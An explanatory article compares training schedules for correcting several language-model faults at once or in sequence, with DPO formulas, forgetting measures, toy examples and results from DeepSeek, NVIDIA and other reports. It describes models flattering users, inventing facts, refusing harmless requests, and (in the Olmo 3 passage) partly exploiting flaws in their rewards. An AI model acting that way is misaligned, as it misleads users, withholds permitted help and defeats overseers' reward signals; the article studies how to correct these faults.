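# Correcting several unwanted model behaviours together or one at a time in fine-tuning

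## The choice and how to measure it

Fine-tuning is the further training that developers give a language model after it has learned to predict text from a large, general body of writing. It can add skills or correct behaviour. Suppose a developer has a model with three faults. It flatters users, for example by praising a weak business plan when its author seems proud of it. It invents facts, such as court rulings. It also refuses harmless requests, for example by lecturing a gardener about violence when asked how to kill slugs. For each fault, the developer first writes a *behavioural requirement*, a testable statement of how the model should or should not behave, such as "does not refuse harmless requests". A *correction* is the training meant to make the model meet one requirement. The developer then has to choose a *schedule*, which is how the three corrections are arranged in time.

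Joint training makes all the corrections in the same run. The developer mixes the three sets of training examples, or adds up three rewards or three losses (a loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the output the examples are meant to teach, and training lowers it). The sum is usually weighted, since somebody must decide how much flattery matters relative to invention. Combining several objectives into one number in this way is called scalarization. In sequential training, the developer corrects flattery first, then corrects invention in the resulting model, and then corrects the refusals. The three corrections can be made in six different orders. The developer may also mix some of the earlier data into a later stage, which is called replay. The remaining schedule makes each correction in a separate copy of the original model and then combines the copies, for example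 by model merging, which averages or adds up the changes in their parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what a model does) without further training.

Results on requirements like these can move in opposite directions from one model to the next. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Sonnet 5 flattered users and invented facts markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but refused more legitimate requests in coding tests related to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, reports similarly mixed results. Tested without standing instructions from a product, the model refused none of the benign prompts, compared with 0.03% for the earlier Mythos 5, but it responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 97.09%. On factual questions it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right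 answers and more wrong ones. These figures can't show which schedule of corrections is better, because the models differ in many other ways, but a developer who looked only at an overall score would have missed most of these changes.

### How a correction changes the model

A language model's parameters determine the probability it gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the parameters by gradient descent, which repeats two steps. It computes a gradient, which lists how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter moved a little, and then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The methods differ mainly in where the loss comes from.

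Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with answers to imitate. It raises the probability of each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. To reduce over-refusal, a developer would collect harmless questions that sound alarming and pair each with a helpful reply. People or other models usually write these replies, so the model may be learning from text it would rarely have produced itself.

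In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scorer gives each a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more probable. This is on-policy training because the answers come from the current model. The scorer is often another network, called a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. People compare two answers to a prompt, and the reward model learns scores r₁ and r₂ such that people prefer answer 1 with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Training then raises the language model's average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model. It matters because the reward model is reliable only on answers roughly like those it learned from.

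Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. It works on pairs of answers to a prompt x, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l. Write π for the probability that the model gives an answer and π_ref for the probability under the frozen reference model. Then

m = log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

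loss = −log σ(β·m), averaged over all pairs,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start the model and the reference are usually identical, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, m becomes log 4, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, relative to the reference, get more weight in the gradient. Only the difference counts, however: the loss also falls when both answers become less probable, provided the rejected one loses more.

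When a developer runs several DPO stages in sequence, each stage needs a reference model. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) used the model from the start of each stage, which mirrors common practice. The DPO formula then ties the new model to the one produced by the previous correction, but only on the prompts in the new data, so it doesn't directly protect the model's answers to the old prompts.

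All these methods can adjust every parameter or only a few. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each chosen matrix the product of two thin ones. Only the thin matrices, called an adapter, are trained. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536. One of the thin matrices starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. After training, the developer can add the product to the frozen matrix, and can later subtract it and add a different one. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the size of a saved correction from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Corrections this small take little space to store separately, which the separate schedule requires, but two adapters may not work properly when both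 are switched on.

### Speed, stability and forgetting

*Speed*, here, is the amount of training a schedule needs until every requirement passes. The developer has to set the pass marks beforehand, and the word "every" carries weight, because a model that passes on flattery after an hour and still fails on invention after a week has taken more than a week. *Stability* is how much the scores swing on the way. *Forgetting* is the fall in performance on an earlier correction caused by later training. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, define it for a correction A followed by a correction B:

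forgetting = Acc_A(after A) − Acc_A(after A, then B),

where Acc_A is the accuracy on A's test. A negative value means that training on B improved A.

The following made-up scores show the inputs to the formula. They are the percentages of test cases passed in a sequential run that corrects flattery, then invention, then over-refusal.

| Time of test | Does not flatter | Does not invent facts | Does not refuse harmless requests |
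|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| After the flattery correction | 90 | 52 | 58 |
| After the invention correction | 84 | 85 | 41 |
| After the over-refusal correction | 78 | 75 | 92 |

Forgetting is 12 points for flattery (90 − 78) and 10 for invention (85 − 75). With a pass mark of 80, the run is not over, because both requirements had passed and now fail. A developer who tested only the finished model would see 75 for invention and could not tell whether the correction had never worked, which calls for better data, or had worked and then been partly lost, which calls for replay or a different order. The fall from 58 to 41 in the last column is a side effect of teaching the model to admit ignorance, and it leaves the last stage with more to repair. It does not count as forgetting under the formula, because the developer had not yet corrected over-refusal.

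So every requirement needs a test after every stage, including requirements not yet trained. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out such a grid of scores for sequences of tasks in general and use it to compute *backward transfer*, the average of each earlier task's final score minus its score just after its own stage. This is forgetting with the sign reversed, and in the table it is −11. The tests also have to use the same scale. Bhandari and colleagues changed the DPO reference between training stages but tested every model against the original one, because margins over different references would not be comparable.

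Forgetting can look small because the correction never raised the score in the first place, so the developer should report the score just after that correction's stage as well as the later drop. Joint training has no separate stage for each correction, so its counterpart to forgetting is interference, the drop in one correction's score caused by training another at the same time. To measure interference with correction A, the developer needs an extra run that trains A alone, whose score on A can be compared with the joint model's.

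Tests at the end of each stage can still miss large temporary drops in accuracy. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) trained image classifiers on sequences of tasks with replay and tested them after every update. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply whenever a new task began, then partly recovered before the usual test. In a sequence of 20 tasks, the average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy on earlier tasks during training averaged 0.5%. Testing only every thousand updates gave a figure of 3.6% for that low point. De Lange and colleagues also propose measuring windowed forgetting, which is the largest fall in accuracy between any two tests within a fixed number of consecutive tests, averaged over the tasks. Within ten tests, it reached 57 points. These were small image classifiers, and the size of the drops may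 not carry over to language models. Such drops would matter little to a developer who releases only the finished model, but much more to one who updates a model while people are using it.

A comparison of schedules must also give each one the same amount of training. If a developer uses 10,000 examples in each of three sequential stages but only 10,000 in total for the joint run, the sequential schedule gets three times the training. Extra training can also help one schedule and hurt another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained small networks on 20 tasks, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. When they shuffled all the tasks together, five passes through the data instead of one raised accuracy from 83% to 89%. When they trained on the tasks in sequence with no protection against forgetting, five passes per task instead of one lowered accuracy from 53% to 43%. Backward transfer,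 the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after training on later ones, fell from −8 points to −40. The extra passes alone widened the accuracy gap between the schedules from 30 points to 46.

What counts as the budget is partly a matter of choice. Replayed examples take as much computation as new ones. Separate corrections can run in parallel on different machines, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Trial runs to find good weights for a joint loss also use computation, but a count of training examples leaves them out.

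### A model with two parameters

A constructed example small enough for pencil and paper shows where the schedules part. The model has two parameters, x and y, both 0 at the start. Two corrections have the losses

L_A = ½(x − 1)² and L_B = ½(x + y − 3)².

Correction A is complete when x = 1, and correction B is complete when x + y = 3. Both equations hold at (1, 2), so a single model can meet both requirements. The developer uses plain gradient descent and runs each stage until its loss stops falling.

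Joint training on L_A + L_B ends at (1, 2), where both losses are 0. With small steps, L_B first pushes x past its final value to about 1.32, so L_A reaches 0, rises to about 0.05 and then falls again.

If A is trained first and B second, the stage for A moves the model to (1, 0), since L_A does not depend on y. The gradient of L_B has equal parts in x and y, so the stage for B raises both by the same amount until their sum is 3, and the model ends at (2, 1). There L_B is 0 but L_A is 0.5. Raising y alone would also have brought L_B to 0, but training on B moved x away from 1 because L_B has no penalty for doing so. In the opposite order, the model goes to (1.5, 1.5) and then to (1, 1.5), which leaves L_A at 0 and L_B at 0.125, a quarter of the loss left by the first order.

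Repeating the cycle gradually repairs the damage. A second round of A then B moves the model from (2, 1) to (1, 1) and then to (1.5, 1.5), and a third round brings it to (1.25, 1.75). Each repeat halves the distance to (1, 2) and so quarters the remaining loss, from 0.5 to 0.125 to 0.031. If a correction passes when its loss is below 0.05, training A first takes three rounds and training B first takes two.

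The separate schedule also fails to minimise both losses. Training on A alone gives (1, 0), and training on B alone gives (1.5, 1.5). Adding the two changes gives (2.5, 1.5), where L_A is 1.125 and L_B is 0.5, because both corrections moved x. Averaging them gives (1.25, 0.75), which lowers L_A to 0.031 but leaves L_B at 0.5.

The halving has a geometric explanation. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied models whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, with sequences of tasks that one set of weights could solve together. They showed that each stage, run to convergence, moves the parameters to the nearest point that solves the current task. In the example, the solutions to the two tasks form lines that cross at 45 degrees. Each stage moves the parameters from one line to the nearest point on the other,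 and a full round multiplies their distance from the crossing by cos² 45°, which is ½. A single pass through two tasks causes no forgetting, whatever the labels, only if all the angles between them are 0 or 90 degrees. The worst case for a single pass is 45 degrees. Tasks at a very small angle cause little forgetting at first, but repeating them reduces it very slowly.

With more tasks, the order can matter a great deal. Evron and colleagues constructed long sequences in which the model trains on each task once and ends up losing almost everything it had learned, even though a single solution fits all the tasks. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves that when such tasks come in random order without repeats, the upper bound on expected forgetting shrinks as the number of tasks grows. A deliberately chosen order can do worse than a random one. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better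 Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) examines rules that always pick a next task that differs strongly from what came before, and gives a collection of 999 jointly solvable tasks on which a single pass under such rules leads to catastrophic forgetting. These results are for linear models. They carry over to deep networks when the networks behave almost linearly in their parameters, but how close the fine-tuning of a language model comes to that condition is an open question.

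The two requirements can also be incompatible. Suppose L_A = ½(x − 1)² and L_B = ½(x + 1)², so that A is met only at x = 1 and B only at x = −1. Joint training with equal weights settles at x = 0, where each loss is 0.5. Training on A and then B ends at x = −1, where L_A = 2 and L_B = 0, and further rounds only switch which requirement is unmet. Joint training cannot remove the conflict either, but the developer can choose the compromise by setting the weights. With three quarters of the weight on A, the model settles at x = 0.5, where L_A is 0.125 and L_B is 1.125.

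In both cases, the score on A falls while the developer trains on B, so the fall alone doesn't show whether the requirements conflict. Forgetting can occur even when one model could satisfy both requirements, and then a different schedule, or more rounds of the same one, can remove it. If the requirements truly conflict, somebody has to decide which one to prioritize.

### The gradient cosine

Researchers often try to tell such cases apart by comparing gradients. Take the gradients g_A and g_B of the two losses at the same parameters. Their cosine,

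cos = (g_A · g_B) / (|g_A| |g_B|),

is near 1 when the corrections push the parameters in similar directions, near 0 when the directions are unrelated, and near −1 when they are opposed. In the incompatible example it is −1 at the starting point, as one would hope. In the compatible example it is about 0.71 at the start, since both corrections raise x. Once the stage for A is over and the stage for B is under way, it is about −0.71. The requirements are the same throughout and only the place of measurement has changed. A negative cosine therefore shows that a small step for one correction would hurt the other at that point, which is much less than showing that no model could satisfy both.

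Joint training can still go well when the cosine between two tasks' gradients is negative. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call such gradients conflicting but note that averaging them should still lower the combined loss. They expect trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves steeply, because a step then helps the dominant task less, and harms the weaker one more, than the gradients would suggest. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs during joint training and found that their presence or absence did not track performance well.

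A cosine near 0 can still be well above chance, because almost any two directions in a space with billions of dimensions are close to perpendicular. Two random directions in a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.00003. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares training gradients with the direction that leads from a safety-trained model back to its untrained state. Even where significant correlations existed, it reports cosines of only about 0.006 over all parameters, which is still roughly 200 times the chance level. In one layer of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the cosine rose from 0.029 to 0.119 when the comparison was restricted to the 1,000 parameters that safety training had changed most.

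## The case for correcting every behaviour in one run

In the two-parameter example, the stage for B undid part of correction A because its loss did not include A. Joint training removes this cause of damage because a single loss covers every requirement throughout the run. If a step sets one requirement back, that loss rises, and later steps lower it again.

The argument is strongest when the requirements are compatible, meaning that one model can minimise the loss for every correction. Suppose a developer gives each loss a positive weight and trains on the weighted sum. Any model that minimises the sum then meets every requirement, whatever the weights, because the sum reaches its minimum only when every loss does. The developer also doesn't have to choose an order for the corrections, and ten corrections can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. If the requirements conflict, the weights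 determine the compromise, whereas in a sequence it depends on which correction came last and how long its stage ran.

Gradient descent on a deep network may not reach the lowest loss. Joint training also protects a requirement only if the training mix contains examples of it. If a developer trains jointly against flattery, fabrication and over-refusal without data on harmful requests, the model can get worse at handling them, just as it can in a sequential run.

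### Ways to combine the corrections

The simplest method is to mix the data in each training batch, drawing, say, 50% of the examples from the flattery data, 30% from the invention data and 20% from the refusal data. On average, each update is then the same as for a single loss that weights the three corrections 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This works if all the corrections use the same kind of loss, but answer length can shift the weights without anyone noticing. If a batch holds equal numbers of 100-token and 1,000-token answers, and the code averages the loss over all tokens, the long answers get ten elevenths of the weight. Averaging the loss within each answer first, then across answers, restores the intended weights.

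A developer can also compute several losses or rewards at every step and add them up. The losses can be of different kinds, such as supervised fine-tuning for one correction and DPO for another. In reinforcement learning, the same answer can receive several scores, but a high score on one requirement can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, training favours an answer that scores 1.0 for not flattering and 0.2 for accuracy over one that scores 0.55 on both, because the totals are 1.2 and 1.1. How much each reward rises depends partly on its covariance with the others across the model's answers. Giving each prompt its own scorer prevents this trade-off within an answer, though all the corrections still change the same parameters.

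With alternating updates, each step trains on one correction, and the run switches between corrections often. If each step's correction is chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight, the average update is the same as for the weighted sum of the corrections' losses. Sequential training differs mainly in that it trains on each correction in one long block.

### A gap that longer training does not close

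Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved that training in sequence can stay worse than joint training no matter how long it runs. They studied two stages, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which the developers of Llama 3 and other open models ran in that order. The proof covers the reverse order, which occurs when someone fine-tunes a model that has already had preference training.

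The theory assumes a simple model. It has parameters θ and gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a fixed list of features φ(y, x), of limited size. The probability of an answer is

π(y | x) = exp(θ · φ(y, x)) / Σ exp(θ · φ(y′, x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Both losses are then convex, so neither has a false minimum in which training could get stuck. A language model fits this description exactly only if training changes nothing but its output layer. Fernando and colleagues believe that the result is still informative for LoRA and for full fine-tuning, and they turn to experiments to support it there.

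They judge a model by its optimality gap. For a weight λ between 0 and 1,

gap = λ·f_DPO(θ) + (1 − λ)·f_SFT(θ) − (the lowest value this weighted sum can take),

where f_DPO and f_SFT are the two losses. The theorem states that there are datasets for which, at every such λ, the expected gap after a DPO stage and an equally long supervised stage stays above a positive constant once the stages are long enough.

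The proof needs one parameter, one preference pair and one supervised example. The losses simplify to

f_DPO = log(1 + e^((θ + 10)/2)) and f_SFT = log(1 + e^(−θ/2)).

The DPO loss falls as θ falls, the supervised loss falls as θ rises, and neither reaches a minimum. The DPO stage therefore lowers θ for as long as it lasts, and the supervised stage then raises it again. Fernando and colleagues show that sufficiently long stages always end with θ at 0 or above. When the two losses have equal weight, the best value of θ is −5. At 0 the weighted loss is more than 0.25 above its minimum, and it keeps rising as θ increases. Extra steps don't help because they also lengthen the supervised stage, which comes last.

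Fernando and colleagues deliberately constructed a worst case with two conflicting objectives, much like the incompatible pair in the previous section, so we can infer little from the theorem about requirements that one model could meet. The joint solution in their example is also poor. At θ = −5 both losses are about 2.58, while a model that gave the two answers equal probability would have a supervised loss of 0.69. The joint model gives the supervised target a probability of about 8%, compared with at least 50% for the sequential model. With a pass mark of 50%, the sequential model meets one requirement and the equally weighted joint model meets neither, even though the joint model's average loss is lower.

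Real data may or may not conflict in this way. Fernando and colleagues matched similar prompts across their two training sets and found some pairs whose answers had almost nothing in common. They took this as a sign of some inconsistency, though less conclusive and less adversarial than in the constructed example.

### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

Fernando and colleagues propose two alternating methods as a remedy. One of them, ALRIGHT, chooses at random before each update which loss to use. With probability λ it uses the DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs, and otherwise it uses the supervised loss on supervised examples. Under the same assumptions as before, and with step sizes suited to the length of the run, the expected gap after T updates is at most a constant times log T / √T, so it shrinks towards zero as T grows, for any λ the developer chooses.

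MAXRIGHT chooses the objective for each update by measuring the losses instead of tossing a coin. It computes how far each loss is above the best value that training on that objective alone could reach, multiplies the two distances by λ and 1 − λ, and updates the model on whichever objective has the larger result. Suppose λ is 0.5, the DPO loss is 0.6 against a best value of 0.4, and the supervised loss is 1.5 against 1.2. The weighted distances are 0.10 and 0.15, so the next update is supervised. The developer has to estimate the best values beforehand by training on each objective separately, which takes extra compute, but the same two estimates can be used for every λ.

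Computing both losses at every step takes a lot of compute, so the practical version of MAXRIGHT computes both only every k steps. In between, it updates only the loss it has just trained on and compares that with the old value of the other. The experiments mostly used k = 10. With k = 1,000, the model swung back and forth between the objectives and ended far from a good compromise, so infrequent checks brought back some of the problems of training in long stages.

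The main test used Llama-3-8B with LoRA adapters, 24,000 instruction-following examples written by GPT-4, and 6,000 pairs of answers ranked by human preference. Neither dataset targets a single fault such as flattery. The sequential runs did supervised fine-tuning first and split four passes through the data between the two stages, as three and one, two and two, or one and three. The table compares these with joint runs with λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Win rate is the percentage of answers that GPT-4-Turbo preferred to the reference answers in the preference data, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

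| Method | Win rate, λ = 0.25 | Win rate, λ = 0.5 | Win rate, λ = 0.75 | MMLU, λ = 0.25 | MMLU, λ = 0.5 | MMLU, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.19 | 65.62 | 59.38 | 73.18 | 72.80 | 72.68 |
| Weighted sum | 81.88 | 84.22 | 88.42 | 73.45 | 73.40 | 72.29 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.28 | 85.78 | 87.34 | 74.66 | 72.65 | 75.50 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.56 | 86.09 | 83.75 | 72.35 | 73.42 | 74.24 |

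The joint methods had win rates 19 to 31 points higher than the sequential run. On MMLU the differences were under three points, and at each weight one of the three joint methods scored below the sequential run.

Forgetting of the preference data does not easily explain the win rates, because these sequential runs ended with DPO and the test prompts came from the same preference dataset. On Pythia-1B, a smaller model, sequential runs in this order came closer to the best DPO loss than the joint runs. Perhaps the DPO stage erased something useful learned in the supervised stage, such as the fuller style of GPT-4's answers. The sequential runs may also have trained for too long, because they always used their full training allowance, while a joint run could stop early once it reached a target set by a reference run. The Pythia runs with DPO first fit the theory better, because the final models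 leaned towards the supervised objective even after five passes of DPO and only one of supervised fine-tuning.

The weighted sum needed more computing resources because the software has to keep the computations for two losses in memory. It took up to 58% longer than sequential training on Llama and over 50% longer on Pythia, where GPU utilisation also rose by more than 35%. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took about as long as sequential training and sometimes less. A developer whose corrections use different kinds of loss can therefore get most of the benefit of a weighted sum by alternating between the losses, without the extra computation.

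### One reinforcement learning stage

DeepSeek applied the idea on a far larger scale. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned reasoning, agent tasks (using tools over many steps) and human alignment in a single reinforcement learning stage. The company wrote that the single stage balanced performance across domains and avoided the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training.

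The joint reinforcement learning run started from a model that had already been partly corrected. DeepSeek first trained specialist models from the same pre-trained base, each with large-scale reinforcement learning in its own field. The fields were writing, general question answering and six specialised domains (mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search). The specialists then generated training data for the final model. Training on these data brought the final model to slightly below the specialists' level, and the joint run closed almost all of the remaining gap.

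Within that stage, different tasks had different rewards. For reasoning and agent tasks, the reward combined rule-based checks of the outcome, a penalty for excessive length, and a bonus for consistent use of one language. For general tasks, another model graded each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. A grader that gives every answer high marks therefore gains no extra influence, though one whose marks vary more still does. The objective averages over tokens within each answer, which prevents long answers from dominating in the way described above. The same setting did not suit every domain, since mathematics did better with a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model, or none.

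DeepSeek did not compare the single stage with a staged run. The experiments in *DeepSeek-V3.2* concern synthetic agent tasks and ways of managing long contexts. A variant trained only on reasoning data scored higher on reasoning tests, for example 96.0 against 93.1 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. But it also had a weaker length penalty and extra data and rewards for mathematical proofs, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

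More direct evidence comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, whose earlier models had separate training stages for different tasks. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company now trains on all of these tasks at once. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it used 21 environments, each a set of tasks with its own scoring, including safety, chat and instruction following. Training on all of them together gave stable gains, while training on one environment alone caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. However, a run on one environment is only the first stage of a sequence, so this result shows how much damage later stages would have to repair but not whether they could repair it. NVIDIA has also not settled on one method. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a joint stage followed by a separate stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the company's Nemotron-Cascade models train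 on one domain after another.

Mixing may also make it harder for a model to exploit the flaws of any one reward. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its family of open models, compared reinforcement learning on mixed data with runs on single domains. The mixed run earned less reward in every domain during training, but scored similarly or better on separate tests. The paper suggests that the models trained on single domains had partly learned to exploit flaws in their rewards. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have wrongly concluded that the domains interfered with one another.

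DeepSeek itself has since given up the mixed stage. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its developers replaced mixed reinforcement learning entirely with on-policy distillation. The model in training, called the student, writes answers, and specialist models, called teachers, supply their own probabilities for each next token. Training then lowers

Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ),

a weighted sum of the student's divergences from its teachers, of which there were more than ten. DeepSeek's researchers say that this avoids the loss of performance often seen with mixed reinforcement learning and with the merging of parameters, but they give no scores to support the claim. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), on a model that DeepSeek (2026) released in September and updated in October, describes the same final stage with over 40 teachers. So DeepSeek's 2026 models still bring all domains together in one last run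 with a weighted objective. What they dropped is the direct pursuit of many rewards at once, which now takes place separately in each specialist.

### Corrections that differ in speed or arrive late

A joint run includes answers that take very different amounts of time. A reply about slugs may take seconds to write and score, while a coding task may take an hour of tool use and testing. If every update waits for the slowest answer, most of the hardware sits idle. If updates use whatever has finished, the early batches contain too many short answers and no longer match the mix the developer chose.

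DeepSeek ran into both problems with V4.1-Flash. Its system generates answers continuously and updates the model whenever enough have finished. To control the proportions, it can limit how many answers from each dataset are in progress at once and discard some of the short ones that finish early. The model may also change several times while a long answer is being written, so the system limits how much outdated text enters training and ignores tokens that are too old. These measures make a mixed run workable, but it takes a good deal of engineering and the training is slightly less on-policy.

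Missing data is a more serious objection, since a joint run needs everything at the start. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, tested this on a student with 1.5 billion parameters and five teachers, for logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following. Training with one teacher at a time left the student 6.2 points below joint training on the average of 14 benchmarks. Qiu then assumed that the earlier teachers were gone but their prompts remained, and in each new stage also trained the student on old prompts, with its own previous version as the teacher. This recovered 5.8 of the 6.2 points when every earlier domain had a fixed share of the training, although the newest domain scored lower than when the old domains shared a smaller allowance. A developer who has lost the prompts as well can't use this method as it stands.

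New requirements also keep arriving after a run has ended. Suppose four corrections arrive one at a time, each with 10,000 examples. Training on each set once takes 40,000 examples, but restarting the joint run from the original model at every arrival takes 10,000, then 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000, or 100,000 in all. This repeated training is expensive for a large model. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on V3.2's post-training as on its pre-training. If the run is still going, the new correction can be added to it. DeepSeek's developers adjusted the mix of datasets and the set of teachers while V4.1-Flash was training. After release, it is cheaper to continue training the released model on the new data mixed with some of the old, which is sequential training with replay.

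## The case for correcting one behaviour at a time

One reason to train in sequence is that some requirements arrive late. Advocates of sequential training argue that even a developer who has all the data at the start may do better to correct the behaviours one at a time.

One correction may need short answers and a few hundred updates, while another needs long answers and thousands of updates. Training in stages lets the developer choose settings for each correction and end each stage when the model meets that correction's requirement, whereas a joint run needs settings that suit every correction. Stages also make faults easier to trace. If the model starts lecturing gardeners after the invention stage, the developer knows which data and which reward to suspect, and can rerun that stage from the copy saved before it. After a joint run, the developer may have to train the model again several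 times, leaving out a different correction each time, to find the cause.

However, a later stage can undo part of an earlier one, as in the two-parameter example. The case for stages therefore depends on how much of the earlier work later stages undo in practice, and on whether a developer can limit this by choosing the order and the rewards well.

### Nemotron-Cascade, stage by stage

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that went through supervised fine-tuning and then five stages of reinforcement learning, with tests after every stage. The table gives scores for an 8-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. In ArenaHard, a judge model compares answers to difficult user prompts. IFEval checks whether the model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The other tests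 cover competition mathematics, competitive programming and fixing bugs in real software.

| Latest stage | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| Human feedback | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
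| Code | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software engineering | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

In the human-feedback stage, a reward model with 72 billion parameters scored the answers for about 800 updates. Wang and colleagues left out mathematics and competitive programming prompts because the reward model's scores for those answers were less reliable than the automatic checks used in later stages. An early run that included mathematics prompts lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. Even without programming prompts, the stage raised the LiveCodeBench score by more than ten points, apparently because the model's answers became less wordy and repetitive.

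It also cut the IFEval score by 20.7 points, undoing some of what the model had learned in supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues say this happened because the human-feedback prompts resembled the IFEval prompts and the reward model favoured qualities that can clash with strict instructions.

The instruction stage used a program that checks whether an answer obeys its constraints. On its own, this reward hurt ArenaHard in early experiments, since a badly written summary earns full marks as long as it stays under 300 words. For the model in the table, the remedy was to train instruction following only on direct answers, without written-out reasoning. For models that always reason first, the researchers changed the reward to

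r = 1 + σ(q) if the answer obeys every constraint, and r = 0 otherwise,

where σ is the function from the DPO loss and q is the human-feedback reward model's score, standardised across the answers to the same prompt. An obedient answer of average quality earns 1.5 and a disobedient one earns nothing, however well written. With this reward, the 14-billion-parameter model gained 25.1 points on IFEval and lost 2.9 on ArenaHard. The remedy is partly joint training, because the reward for the earlier correction stays in force while the model learns the later one.

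The settings differed widely across the remaining stages. In the mathematics stage, the limit on answer length rose from 24,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 40,000. Each step lasted 100 to 200 updates, depending on how quickly the share of cut-off answers reached 10%. A wrong answer scored 0, and an answer that mixed languages scored −1. In the code stage, that penalty hurt performance, so answers that mixed languages scored 0. Running the test programs for one batch of code took 1,172 seconds, or 416 after the researchers let the checks overlap with other work. Mathematics answers take a tiny fraction of that time to check. The software stage rewarded patches that resembled a human engineer's. It began with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens and moved to 24,000 once the reward levelled off, because starting at 24,000 gave worse results.

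By the formula for forgetting, the model lost 2.2 points on ArenaHard between the human-feedback stage and the end of training, 0.2 on IFEval after its own stage, 1.8 on AIME and 0.4 on LiveCodeBench. The average loss is just over one point, which is small compared with the gains. But most of these stages taught skills. The human-feedback stage comes closest to correcting behaviour, and none of the reported tests measures flattery or refusals. The researchers also didn't train a joint model on the same data, so the scores don't show that training in stages works better than mixing the data.

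### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Wang and colleagues offer several reasons for these small losses. Because their reinforcement learning is on-policy, an old habit keeps appearing in the training data and survives if it still earns reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the earlier examples are absent unless the developer replays them. Reinforcement learning also reinforces any answer that earns a high reward, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model towards particular words. Finally, the rewards in these stages are largely compatible, since a more concise and accurate answer helps in almost every domain.

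These explanations were offered after the fact, and there was no matching supervised sequence for comparison. The argument about old habits also has a gap for behaviour. A mathematics stage has no prompts in which a proud author shares a weak business plan, so it never rewards the model for frank criticism. Whether the flattery correction lasts depends on how much the mathematics updates disturb it, and NVIDIA had removed the penalty for moving away from a reference model, which could have limited that disturbance.

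The researchers also note that forgetting can still occur when the reward of a new stage sharply conflicts with an earlier one, particularly if the prompts are similar. Their example is a reward for brevity followed by a reward for detailed, step-by-step reasoning. They reduced this risk by keeping the prompts of different stages as distinct as possible. A developer correcting over-refusal can't do the same, because the training has to include the harmless questions that the model wrongly refuses. These sound like dangerous questions, which an earlier stage may have rewarded the model for refusing. This kind of forgetting may therefore matter more for unwanted behaviours than it did for mathematics and code.

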